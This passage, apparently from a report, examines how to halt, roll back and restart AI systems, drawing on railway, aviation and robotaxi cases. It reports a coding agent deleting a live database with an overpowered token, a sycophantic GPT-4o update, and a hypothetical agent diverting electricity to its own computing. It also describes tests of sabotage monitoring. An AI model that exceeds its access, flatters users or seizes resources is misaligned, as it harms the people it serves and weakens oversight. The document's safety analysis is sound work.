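Hand brakes and air brakes together held the train with 80% more force than necessary. The engineer had set hand brakes on seven vehicles, which supplied about a third of the force needed, and the locomotives' air brakes supplied the rest. But air brakes leak, and these held only while an engine ran to keep up the pressure. The engineer tested the hand brakes with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so the test could not show that the hand brakes alone were too weak.

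Shortly before midnight the engine caught fire. Firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions, and left. About an hour after the shutdown, the air pressure had fallen so far that the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of the town at 65 miles per hour, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

The backup defences did not help. Because of its wiring, one device failed to apply the brakes when the firefighters cut the electrical power. The train's automatic brakes would have come on if the air had escaped at about 3 pounds per square inch a minute, but it was escaping at about 1. The railway's traffic controller knew that no engine was running and assumed that the engineer had set enough hand brakes.

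A temporary hold can keep an AI system stopped in much the same way. Suppose an administrator halts an agent by pausing its job queue, but the server resumes paused queues whenever it restarts. A routine update that restarts the server would set the agent running again. To learn whether one safeguard is enough, the administrator has to test it with the others switched off, ideally on a copy of the system.

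Perez points out that the regulators' response addressed how to secure a stopped train, not when to stop one. Transport Canada, for example, prohibited railways from leaving locomotives unattended on main track while coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

### A shutdown sequence for AI

The table applies the same steps in the same order to a hospital tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency and to a fleet of driverless taxis.

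| Step | Hospital triage tool | Driverless taxi fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuse new work | New arrivals go to a nurse | The booking system offers no more rides |
| 2. Let safe tasks finish | Blood tests already ordered go ahead | Cars finish their trips or drop passengers at a safe kerb |
| 3. Hold or cancel the rest | Nobody goes to the minor-injuries clinic on the tool's advice | Empty cars cancel their pick-ups and park |
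| 4. Revoke credentials | The tool can no longer change the waiting list | Parked cars lose permission to drive but keep their lights, doors and phone link |
| 5. Hand over | Nurses reassess everyone who is waiting | Crews collect cars that are in the way |
| 6. Preserve evidence | Staff copy the inputs, rankings and model version | Staff copy the video, sensor data and software version |
| 7. Confirm | Someone checks the waiting list for new changes by the tool | Someone compares each car's reported position with reports from the street |

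The handover is the fifth step, but the people taking over have to be ready before the first. Suppose the triage tool has been underrating infections in older patients. Thirty people are waiting, 12 more arrive each hour, and a nurse needs three minutes to assess each one. The 30 require 90 minutes of nursing time, and new arrivals add 36 minutes of work every hour. Two nurses would catch up in about 64 minutes, but one would need almost four hours. If six of the 30 are older people with signs of infection, two nurses who start with them can reassess all six in about 13 minutes while also assessing new arrivals.

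The hospital may cancel blood tests that patients need if it revokes the tool's credentials too early. That risk is worth taking only if an intruder controls the tool.

Restarting a server can wipe whatever the program held in working memory, and installing an older model can overwrite the faulty one, so the hospital should copy the evidence before anyone attempts a repair. It needs the tool's inputs and the instructions and settings in force at the time. It also needs the outputs, because many models can give different answers to the same input. If a developer hosts the model, the hospital should ask the developer to keep the faulty version available. A digital fingerprint, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file, can later show that nobody tampered with the copies. The copies will contain patients' records, so few people should have access to them.

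AI law offers little guidance on stopping safely or restarting. Perez surveyed 40 laws and policies on AI and found seven with binding requirements on stopping. None of them fully covers what to preserve or when operation may resume.

### Stopped robotaxis and blocked streets

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo driverless taxis stopped around the city. The California State Assembly counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company clear the streets.

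When one self-driving car can't handle a situation, stopping and asking a remote worker for help may be a good enough safe state. This is inadequate when a single cause stops hundreds of cars, because they all need the same few people at once. If 60 cars are blocking traffic and each of ten crews takes 20 minutes to move a car, clearing the streets takes two hours.

A safe state can also run out, because a waiting car, like the train at Nantes, depends on a supply that somebody has to maintain. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars idling in San Francisco's holiday traffic drained their batteries and blocked the road, for hours according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) also reports the strandings. Three days earlier, California had begun to require robotaxi companies to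 answer emergency responders' calls within 30 seconds, but answering a call does not clear the road when a car's battery is flat.

Staying still is sometimes the right choice. In October 2023 a human driver struck a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car stopped, then moved off and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Clearing the road after a collision is usually sensible, but not when someone is under the car. Designers therefore need to define several safe states and a reliable way to choose between them.

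California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used to learn of stranded cars from social media and the news. Under its April 2026 rules, companies must report every time somebody has to retrieve a car or drive it away. They must also report how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, stood on railway tracks, or was one of several that stopped together. These are good measures of how safe a safe state is in practice, and they deserve attention even if robotaxis are safer overall. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises both a CNN investigation that found disruption to emergency services and Waymo's data showing fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have.

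An operator that halts its fleet deliberately can avoid much of this disruption. It can call in the cars with the lowest batteries first, stagger the rest so they don't queue outside the depot, and choose parking places away from fire stations and level crossings.

### When a shared model disappears

An organisation has much less control over timing when a developer or government withdraws a model shared by many customers. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A benefits agency that relied on the model would have been without it for 12 working days.

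Suppose that agency receives 2,000 claims a day and can spare 25 caseworkers, who decide 500 of them. By the time the model returns, 18,000 claims are waiting. The agency can reduce the harm by putting people who face eviction at the front of the queue. It may also be tempted to let the software clear the whole backlog in one night. If the model has a new fault, it could then wrongly refuse hundreds of people before a caseworker has checked any letters.

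Each possible fallback covers a different loss:

- Another model from the same developer helps if the developer withdraws only one version.
- A rival's model covers the loss of the whole developer. The agency has to test it beforehand, because it will make different mistakes, and it may be overloaded if thousands of other customers switch on the same day.
- A downloaded model on the agency's own servers avoids both problems but may be less capable.
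- A simple program with fixed rules could approve the most straightforward claims.
- Staff can take over only if they still know how to do the work. Nurses who have followed a tool's rankings for three years may be out of practice.

Perez argues for fallbacks that do not depend on AI. In one of his scenarios, an agent that allocates electricity diverts it to its own computing and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. The plants need days to recover even after the agent is halted, and during that time the country could draw on a reservoir, whereas another AI model would not help. Losing that much water is realistic, since a bacterial bloom shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in September 2026.

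### How the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service

Restarting a halted system takes a separate decision, as it does with factory machinery. In a software circuit breaker's half-open state, that decision is automated. Automation suits a lost connection better than a system that has harmed people. Aviation has a much more demanding procedure.

The 737 MAX had an automatic function, MCAS, that could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor. After a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the model keep flying and ordered pilots to follow a revised emergency procedure. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. The FAA (2020) explains that by 13 March it had compared tracking data from the second flight with flight recorder data from the first and found a possible common cause. It grounded the fleet that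 day but let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

Boeing's first repairs focused on MCAS. The wider review then found a very rare flight-computer failure that pilots also had to correct quickly. Boeing added a monitor that compares the two flight computers and shuts down erroneous commands. If the FAA had lifted the grounding order after the first repair, the planes would have returned to service with that weakness. The final design also relies less on a person reacting in time, which is a good aim for AI systems whose main safeguard is a human overseer.

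The FAA handled all approvals of the MCAS changes itself instead of delegating any to Boeing. It also commissioned a review by experts who had played no part in certifying the original aircraft. The FAA had good reason to keep the decision away from the manufacturer. A report cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020) found that schedule, cost and production pressures at Boeing had compromised safety.

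The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists tests of software failures, trials with crews from four airlines, and certification flights. The review took more than 60,000 staff hours. The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, 20 months after imposing it. It required proof that Boeing had dealt with the known hazards, but did not wait for Ethiopia to finish investigating the second crash.

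Even then, airlines had to meet conditions before flying again. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) required corrective work on existing US aircraft before further flight, as well as new pilot training. Each aircraft also needed a sensor test and a trial flight, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*. American Airlines planned its first flights for late December, and United and Southwest for early 2021.

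A hospital cannot spend 20 months on its triage tool, but it can follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. Its head of clinical safety should make the decision, because the vendor wants its product back in use and the finance director is paying for the extra nurses. The return could have four stages:

1. The repaired tool ranks the preserved cases, including the patients it got wrong.
2. It ranks live patients without showing the results to staff, and a clinician compares them with the nurses' rankings.
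3. It suggests a ranking that a nurse must confirm.
4. It works alone on one shift, then on all of them.

Before each stage, the hospital should write down which results would send the tool back to the previous stage. The preserved cases can expose the known fault within minutes, but only new patients can reveal faults introduced by the repair, so the second stage has to last long enough for rare faults to appear. If the tool misjudges one patient in 500, and 288 arrive each day, the chance of seeing no error in one day is (1 − 1/500)<sup>288</sup>, or 56%. Over a week, that chance falls to about 2%.

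### Robotaxis that returned, and one company that did not

Waymo's freeway service shows that a staged return can still fail. Federal records list 13 incidents in which Waymo cars entered closed construction areas on highways, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, the company's safety committee first suspended highway driving in Phoenix. Waymo paused highway driving everywhere in May 2026 and recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software repair. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reported that freeway rides returned in late July, starting with Phoenix.

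On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, saying the incursions had continued "despite a prior restriction and corrective actions" (Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Returning the cars one city at a time limits how many people a remaining fault can hurt, but it tests the repair only if the cars meet enough construction zones. Waymo could learn more by sending cars with safety drivers through mock closures.

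A restriction may also turn out to be too narrow. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that in April 2026 Waymo limited where its cars could drive to keep them away from flooded high-speed roads. SFist (2026) reported that the following month Waymo suspended all service in four cities because of extreme weather and cars driving into floodwater.

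The DMV gave Pony.ai its permit back about a year after the 2021 crash but required a safety driver in the car. Cruise never regained its driverless permit after the 2023 collision. The DMV had acted after claims that Cruise misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the part that showed the dragging. A regulator has little basis for approving a restart if it cannot trust the company's evidence, even if the repair is good.

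Since April 2026 the DMV has been able to limit a company's fleet size, hours, road types or operating area. Before that, it could only suspend or revoke a permit. A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem. To return to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. This requirement covers more than the original fault, as the 737 MAX review did, but Popa's account gives no pass mark or required mileage. Waymo's cars still run on ordinary streets, so the company can gather evidence there at lower speeds. That evidence will be weaker for freeways, because a car has less time to notice a closed lane there.

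## Reverting a model and undoing what it has done

Restarting a halted system often means going back to an older version of its model, but this leaves in place whatever the faulty version has already done. An organisation may therefore have to revert three things:

- The model and its settings, including the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that accompanies every request.
- The system's stored state. This includes the notes an agent keeps between tasks, searchable indexes of documents, and any later fine-tuning, meaning further training on new examples.
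- Effects in the world, such as letters, payments and deleted files.

Suppose the faulty version at the benefits agency wrote "income above limit" in the file of each of the 3,000 people it wrongly refused. If the agency restores the old model and one of these people applies again, it reads the note and refuses the claim. If the contractor has fine-tuned another model on the past three weeks' decisions, that model will probably make the same mistake. The agency can clean up the notes much more easily if each one records which version wrote it.

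*Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that an agent's context, the text it is working from, can always be restored to an earlier point, but the outside world often can't be. Researchers have paid little attention to reversing either. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed, only 27 offered any kind of rollback, and very few of those could reverse an outside effect such as a payment.

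Even settings are hard to restore without a saved copy. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), putting back a saved prompt restored an agent's original behaviour. The researchers then hid the old prompt and had a program write three replacements. With these, task outcomes differed from the original ones by about 17 percentage points more than outcomes differed between two runs of the unchanged agent. The test was narrow because the replacements closely resembled one another, but saving a copy of a prompt takes almost no effort.

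### Making a release reversible

A program pins a version when it requests a model by its exact name. It can instead use a label such as "gpt-5.2-chat-latest", through which OpenAI offered a February 2026 update, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*. The program then gets both improvements and new faults automatically. Its owner can return to the old version only if the model's developer still offers it under its own name.

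In a gradual release, the new version handles a small share of the work while the old one does the rest. If the agency had given the new version 5% of its claims, the payslip fault would have caused ten wrongful refusals a day instead of 200, or 150 over the three weeks instead of 3,000. Comparing the two versions would also have helped the agency find the cause, because a change in the payroll data would have affected both.

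The drawback of gradual release is that evidence builds up slowly. A circuit breaker that counts refusals in batches of 500 claims needs five days to fill a batch at 5% of normal volume, and a quarter of a day at full volume. In either case, the new version has wrongly refused about 50 people by the time the batch is full. Gradual release helps most with faults that take weeks to appear, for instance through appeals.

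A feature flag is a setting that changes a program's behaviour without new code. The agency could use one to turn off refusals in seconds. Engineers should remove flags they no longer need, because Knight Capital's losses began when new code reused an old flag.

A warm copy is an old version of the model that stays loaded on running servers, so the operator can redirect requests to it immediately. The operator has to pay for machines that mostly sit idle, and the copy is only useful in an emergency if those machines can handle the full workload.

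### What can break a rollback

The old version may not correctly process data that the new one has written. Suppose the new version records a claimant's earnings separately for each employer, while the old version is designed for a single total. After a rollback, the old version might treat the first employer's figure as the total and approve people who earn too much to qualify. The agency can avoid this by having the new version write both formats until the old version is no longer needed.

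The old version may also no longer be available. OpenAI brought back its GPT-4o model after the troubled launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reported that the company would then retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following February, though developers who used the model in their own programs were not affected at that point. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). An organisation that plans to fall back on a hosted model should find out when the developer intends to retire it.

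Other products may depend on a particular model version. In May 2026 OpenAI removed canvas, a feature for editing text and code, from its GPT-5.5 models. Paying users could keep it for a while, but only with older models. A rollback can also take away a tool that staff have started using, if it works only with the new version.

Finally, a rollback brings back the old version's flaws. If the new version blocked a known way around the model's safeguards, rolling back reopens it.

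### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI first explained the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates to 29 April, and then more fully on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

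The first account attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback, and the second explains how that happened. OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce answers that score higher. For this update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the part of the score that had limited sycophancy.

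Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released it because of these results and later said this was "the wrong call".

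The user trial was unlikely to catch this fault. Many people enjoy flattery, so a trial that measures whether users like a model will favour a flattering one, much as the training did. A gradual release protects people only from faults that its measurements can detect.

OpenAI monitored the model for two days, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The episode lasted about five days, and the prompt change probably made the last two days much less harmful. But neither the prompt change nor the rollback could help anyone who had already acted on the model's advice, and neither account mentions an attempt to find or warn such people.

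OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates and said it would announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after release, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. The sycophancy had not shown up in the measures OpenAI was tracking.

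### Three faults in Claude Code, none of them in the model

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten waiting times | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
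| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug that repeated the deletion at every turn | 26 March to 10 April | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Code quality fell |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not tell the complaints apart from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the faults. The instruction to keep answers short had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found its effect only by removing lines from the system prompt and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

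Switching to an older model would not have fixed this last fault, because the instruction affected Claude Opus 4.6 as well as the newer Opus 4.7. To roll back a change like this, an organisation needs a dated record of every change to prompts, settings and code, as well as a record of its model versions.

Anthropic said it would have more staff use the same version as the public and would release risky changes gradually, with a waiting period to watch for problems. It also reset every subscriber's usage limits to compensate for the bug, which had probably made some customers use up their allowances faster.

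### Undoing what an agent has done

Engineers have four main ways to undo an agent's actions:

- A snapshot is a saved copy of files and running programs, which an administrator can restore.
- A staged commit keeps changes in draft until a person or program accepts them. Before that point, anyone in charge can simply discard them.
- A log of inverse operations records how to reverse each change, for example "set the rent back from £700 to £650".
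- A compensating action, such as a refund, is an option when the other three are not.

Pairing each step of a long task with a compensating action is an idea from database research. *POLAR* (2026) traces it to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem and describes two systems that apply it to AI. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it plans the work, while STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a list of completed actions.

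*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines snapshots of local files with a log of database changes. When an agent changes a database, the software first copies the affected rows, then makes the change and records the identifiers of any new rows. These steps run as a single operation, so a failure cannot leave them half finished. To roll back, the software undoes the logged changes from latest to earliest, then restores the local files from a snapshot. It rejects any request that it could not reverse. The system added about 3% to the time agents took on 50 database tasks. However, the prototype logs only database requests, and the method assumes that nobody else is changing the same data.

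Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested what happens when a colleague edits a file after an agent has changed it. Restoring the snapshot removed the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's work. Merging the versions saved that work if the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits had to be handled separately. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) similarly warns that when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

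Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring something exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent undoing the change must already have the authority to write that state back, and outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the change. In draft ratings of 536 tools that agents can use, they rated 115 of the 203 that change anything (57%) as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with AI assistance, the new rating matched the draft in only 75 cases and was more severe in 67, so the draft may be too optimistic.

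### A business trip that fails at the fourth step

Suppose an agent arranges for an engineer to visit a client. It has five steps to complete:

1. Add the trip to the engineer's calendar.
2. Buy a £400 flight, which carries a £60 cancellation fee.
3. E-mail the client to say that the engineer will arrive on Tuesday.
4. Pay £600 for a hotel room.
5. File the expenses.

At step four the agent sends the payment, but the connection drops before a confirmation arrives. The hotel may already have taken the money. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice, so it should look up the payment first. If the payment went through, the agent can move on to the expenses.

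Suppose the payment failed and the hotel has since sold its last room. No other hotel is available, so the agent has to cancel the trip by undoing its completed steps in reverse order.

| Step to undo | Action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 3. E-mail | Send the client a correction | The client may already have moved other meetings |
| 2. Flight | Cancel it and claim a refund | The £60 fee |
| 1. Calendar | Delete the entry | Nothing, unless a colleague has already planned around it |

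Undoing steps in reverse order matters most when later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent that creates a customer record and then adds an order to it may have to delete the order before the record. Compensating actions can also fail. If an airline's refund system is down, the agent needs to record the pending cancellation and either retry it or pass it to a person.

An agent restored from a snapshot taken before step two would have no record of the flight and might buy another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites several works that found such repetition when a system restored an agent without recording which outside actions had already taken effect. A record of those actions therefore has to be stored separately from the agent's memory.

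The agent could have avoided most of the trouble by first reserving the flight and the room without paying, then paying for both, and e-mailing the client only after both confirmations arrived. If the room had been unavailable, the agent would have had only an unpaid flight reservation to release. OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) tell users of a purchasing agent to check the merchant's confirmation, because a user's approval alone doesn't confirm an order.

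### How well agents recover in tests

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope when an action takes effect but its confirmation is lost, using 12 simulated business tasks such as wire transfers and subscription renewals. Two small open-weight models completed 83.5% of runs when nothing went wrong. When a confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Agents that simply retried the action duplicated it in 53% of trials.

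Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, recovered in only about 21% of cases when they simply retried. The main remedy was for the services they used to check a unique key on each request, which lets a service recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. When all 12 tasks had this protection, the commercial models recovered in 97% of cases with no duplicates.

Recovery also depended on when the failure occurred. When the researchers interrupted an action halfway through on four of the tasks, retrying never worked, even with a key on each request. Checking the state of the service first raised recovery to 26%, but all the successes came from a single task. The services were simulated and the tasks were few, so the exact rates may not carry over to real businesses. Still, a company buying an agent to make payments should check whether its payment service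 recognises repeated requests before it assesses how capable the model is.

Agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard rarely return to an earlier working state on their own after going off course. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, deliberately led such agents off course and checked whether they went back. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model tested, did so less than 1% of the time. Explicit instructions to go back raised the recovery rate by about 18 percentage points on average across the models. A botched recovery can leave the computer in a worse state than before, so an organisation should rely on snapshots and logs outside the agent where it can.

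### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of a system. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent used an access token with far more power than the task needed. It deleted the live customer database with a single request to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

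The same request deleted the backups stored with the database. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Botcrawl reports that PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt newer bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation e-mails.

Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Railway also extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to requests like the agent's. No halt could have been fast enough to prevent the deletion, but either the delay or a backup that the agent's token could not delete would have limited the damage.

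Crane's post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, drew attention to a statement in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The statement is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards whatever the cause. The token and the missing delay are better established and easier to fix.

TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* describes the loss of "hundreds of days" of production work.

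### What nobody can undo

Disclosing information cannot be undone. If an agent e-mails a patient's medical history to the wrong address, the recipient can delete the message but may remember the contents or have copied them. An administrator can make a leaked password useless by changing it, but there is no such remedy for a medical history. The sender can correct a mistaken message, but the recipient may already have acted on it.

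Physical harm is often permanent too, even if the victim is compensated. A developer cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them or somebody else has copied them. If a court orders the model deleted, copies that nobody knows about will remain.

An undo button can hide these limits. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a screen that shows, before a rollback, which steps it will reverse and which it cannot. In the business trip example, the screen would show the client's e-mail as permanently sent, so the engineer would know to telephone.

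### Delay or approval before an irreversible action

If an action cannot be undone, the safeguard has to come before it. A delay gives people time to cancel the action. If the benefits agency held its refusal letters overnight, a circuit breaker that tripped on the first Monday would stop all 200 wrongful refusals before they were sent. The delay has to be longer than it takes to detect the error. If managers check the figures once a month, an overnight hold only delays the wrong letters by a day.

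Approval works better when a person can recognise the mistake from the request, as with the deletion of a live database. It takes too much staff time if an agent has to request it too often. Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval rules to 1,209 recorded runs in which nobody was attacking the agent. The rules would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. At that rate, a company with 1,000 runs a day would have to answer about 1,575 requests, which would take about 13 hours at 30 seconds each.

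A simpler rule, which required approval for every action that changed something, produced almost as many approval requests. But in 29 recorded attacks where the researchers could identify the harmful action, it would have required approval for that action only 18 times, while their own rules would have required it every time. The difference came entirely from web visits. An agent that has read confidential data can leak it just by opening a page, because the address it requests can contain the data, so the researchers' rules required approval for such visits unless the destination was on an approved list.

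Since September 2025, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models have included instructions to minimise irreversible actions, disclose them and prefer reversible ones. This should help, but an agent may misjudge which actions are reversible. A deletion delay imposed by the cloud provider, like Railway's, works even when the agent is wrong. The delay is a problem when a customer urgently needs something erased, such as a file of leaked passwords, so the provider can let a person, but not an agent, approve immediate deletion.

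## Testing the halt and making sure people use it

*Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), from the professional association ISACA, reports that 56% of respondents, who work in IT audit, security and related fields, did not know how long their organisation would take to halt its AI systems after a security incident. Another 32% believed it could do so within an hour, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Most Cybersecurity Staff Don’t Know How Fast They Could Stop a Cyber-Attack*. In the ISACA survey, 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for a halt, and only 12% said it had one and tested it regularly, so most of those who said "within an hour" were probably guessing.

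### An acceptance test

An acceptance test is a set of checks that a system must pass before its owner puts it into service. Suppose a pharmacy chain has an AI assistant on 2,000 counter terminals. Each terminal runs its own copy of the model under a one-hour authorisation lease and answers a question every two minutes. Each is also an endpoint, a place where a halt has to take effect. The chain orders a halt, times it and gets these results:

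| Measure | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time until 50% of terminals stop | 5 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Time until 99% stop | 1 minute | 20 seconds |
| Time until all stop | 10 minutes | 59 minutes |
| Activity left over | None | 35 text messages to patients |
| False halts in 30 days | At most one | None |
| Time to stop with the network cut | 10 minutes | 59 minutes |
| Time to order a halt with the main key holder absent | 5 minutes | 14 minutes |
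| Time to restore service | 2 hours | 90 minutes |

A vendor would probably advertise the first two results, but most of the answers given after the order came from 20 terminals that had lost their connection and kept running until their leases expired. Those 20 gave about 600 answers in nearly an hour. The other 1,980 gave at most 330 in total, assuming each took the full 20 seconds to stop. A ten-minute lease would cut the 600 to about 100 and also fix the network result, but more terminals would then stop during ordinary outages.

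The assistant had scheduled the 35 text messages with a separate messaging service before the halt. The testers found them by checking that service, because the assistant's own log showed no activity. The 14-minute delay happened because the deputy's password had expired, which is easy to fix.

Seeing no false halts in 30 days does not rule out frequent ones. If the true rate were one every ten days, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. The chain should also set its pass marks before the test, since people may come to accept 59 minutes once they know that is what the system can do.

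Testing a halt once is not enough, because a halt that depends on a busy network can work on one run and fail on the next. Anthropic's monitoring for sabotage was similarly inconsistent when the company tested it against 40 simulated attacks in ten trials, Axios reports. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20, which leaves 12 that it caught only sometimes. A single trial could have given the wrong impression of any of those 12.

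The test also has to cover every route a program can use to reach the model. OpenAI tells developers that its monitoring and automatic stopping depend on which interface a request uses and how the request preserves the conversation. A company with two programs that connect in different ways should test both, and repeat the test when either changes.

### Drills

An acceptance test leaves out the time people take to notice a fault and decide what to do, because everyone is ready. An unannounced drill includes that time. At the benefits agency, an exercise leader could add a run of faulty refusals for invented claimants on a Friday afternoon and time how long somebody takes to halt refusals. The leader should tell one senior manager beforehand, make sure no letters go out, and be able to call off the drill if a real emergency begins.

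Another kind of drill halts a small share of live work. Netflix popularized a similar practice with Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly switches off servers in its live service during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. The agency could halt 1% of its claims for a day, leaving one caseworker 20 claims to decide. This would test whether the cut works on real claims and whether caseworkers still know how to decide them. It would not test whether the agency could find the 100 caseworkers it needs for a full halt, so an occasional drill with 10% of claims is worth the extra trouble.

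If several firms control parts of the system, the drill should also include calling each firm's emergency number outside working hours and asking for someone who can revoke access. If each of four firms has a 90% chance of producing that person within ten minutes, independently of the others, the chance that all four will do so is only 66%. During the power cut in San Francisco, one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold to Waymo, and the city's dispatchers would have benefited from discovering in a drill that such delays were possible.

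Finance has a model for testing across firms. US exchanges must test their backup systems with selected member firms at least once a year and coordinate these tests across the industry. The tests are meant to show that trading can continue after a failure, but firms could also use them to practise halting trading.

AI developers have started to let outsiders test their controls. The research nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Axios. This was a demanding test of detection, but it didn't show how quickly staff would act on a warning.

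### Why people leave a working stop unused

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Perez describes surveillance video in which riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. About 12 people passed him, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026). A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

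The riders at Davis may not have noticed the button, or may not have thought they were allowed to press it. Indifference does not fully explain why they didn't press it. Two of them pulled at McCluskey before moving on, so they had seen that he needed help. Perez also cites a study of video from several countries in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts.

After McCluskey's death, the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) ran a campaign reminding riders to use the stop buttons. On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing and injured her hand, and somebody stopped it within about two minutes. The campaign may have helped, but so may the position of the person who pressed the button, who was riding just ahead of her, according to WHDH (2026). The people who passed McCluskey were on a parallel staircase. Riders may also have learned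 about the button from news coverage of his death. We can't separate these effects using only two accidents, but a reminder takes so little effort that it is worth giving anyway.

Pilots know they can abandon a landing, but they rarely do so even when policy calls for it. Airlines generally require a go-around, in which the crew climbs away and tries again, if an aircraft is too fast, too high or badly lined up as it nears the runway. About 4% of approaches are unstable in this sense, and only about 3% of those end in a go-around, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). Out of 100,000 approaches, about 4,000 are unstable, and crews land anyway in about 3,880 of them.

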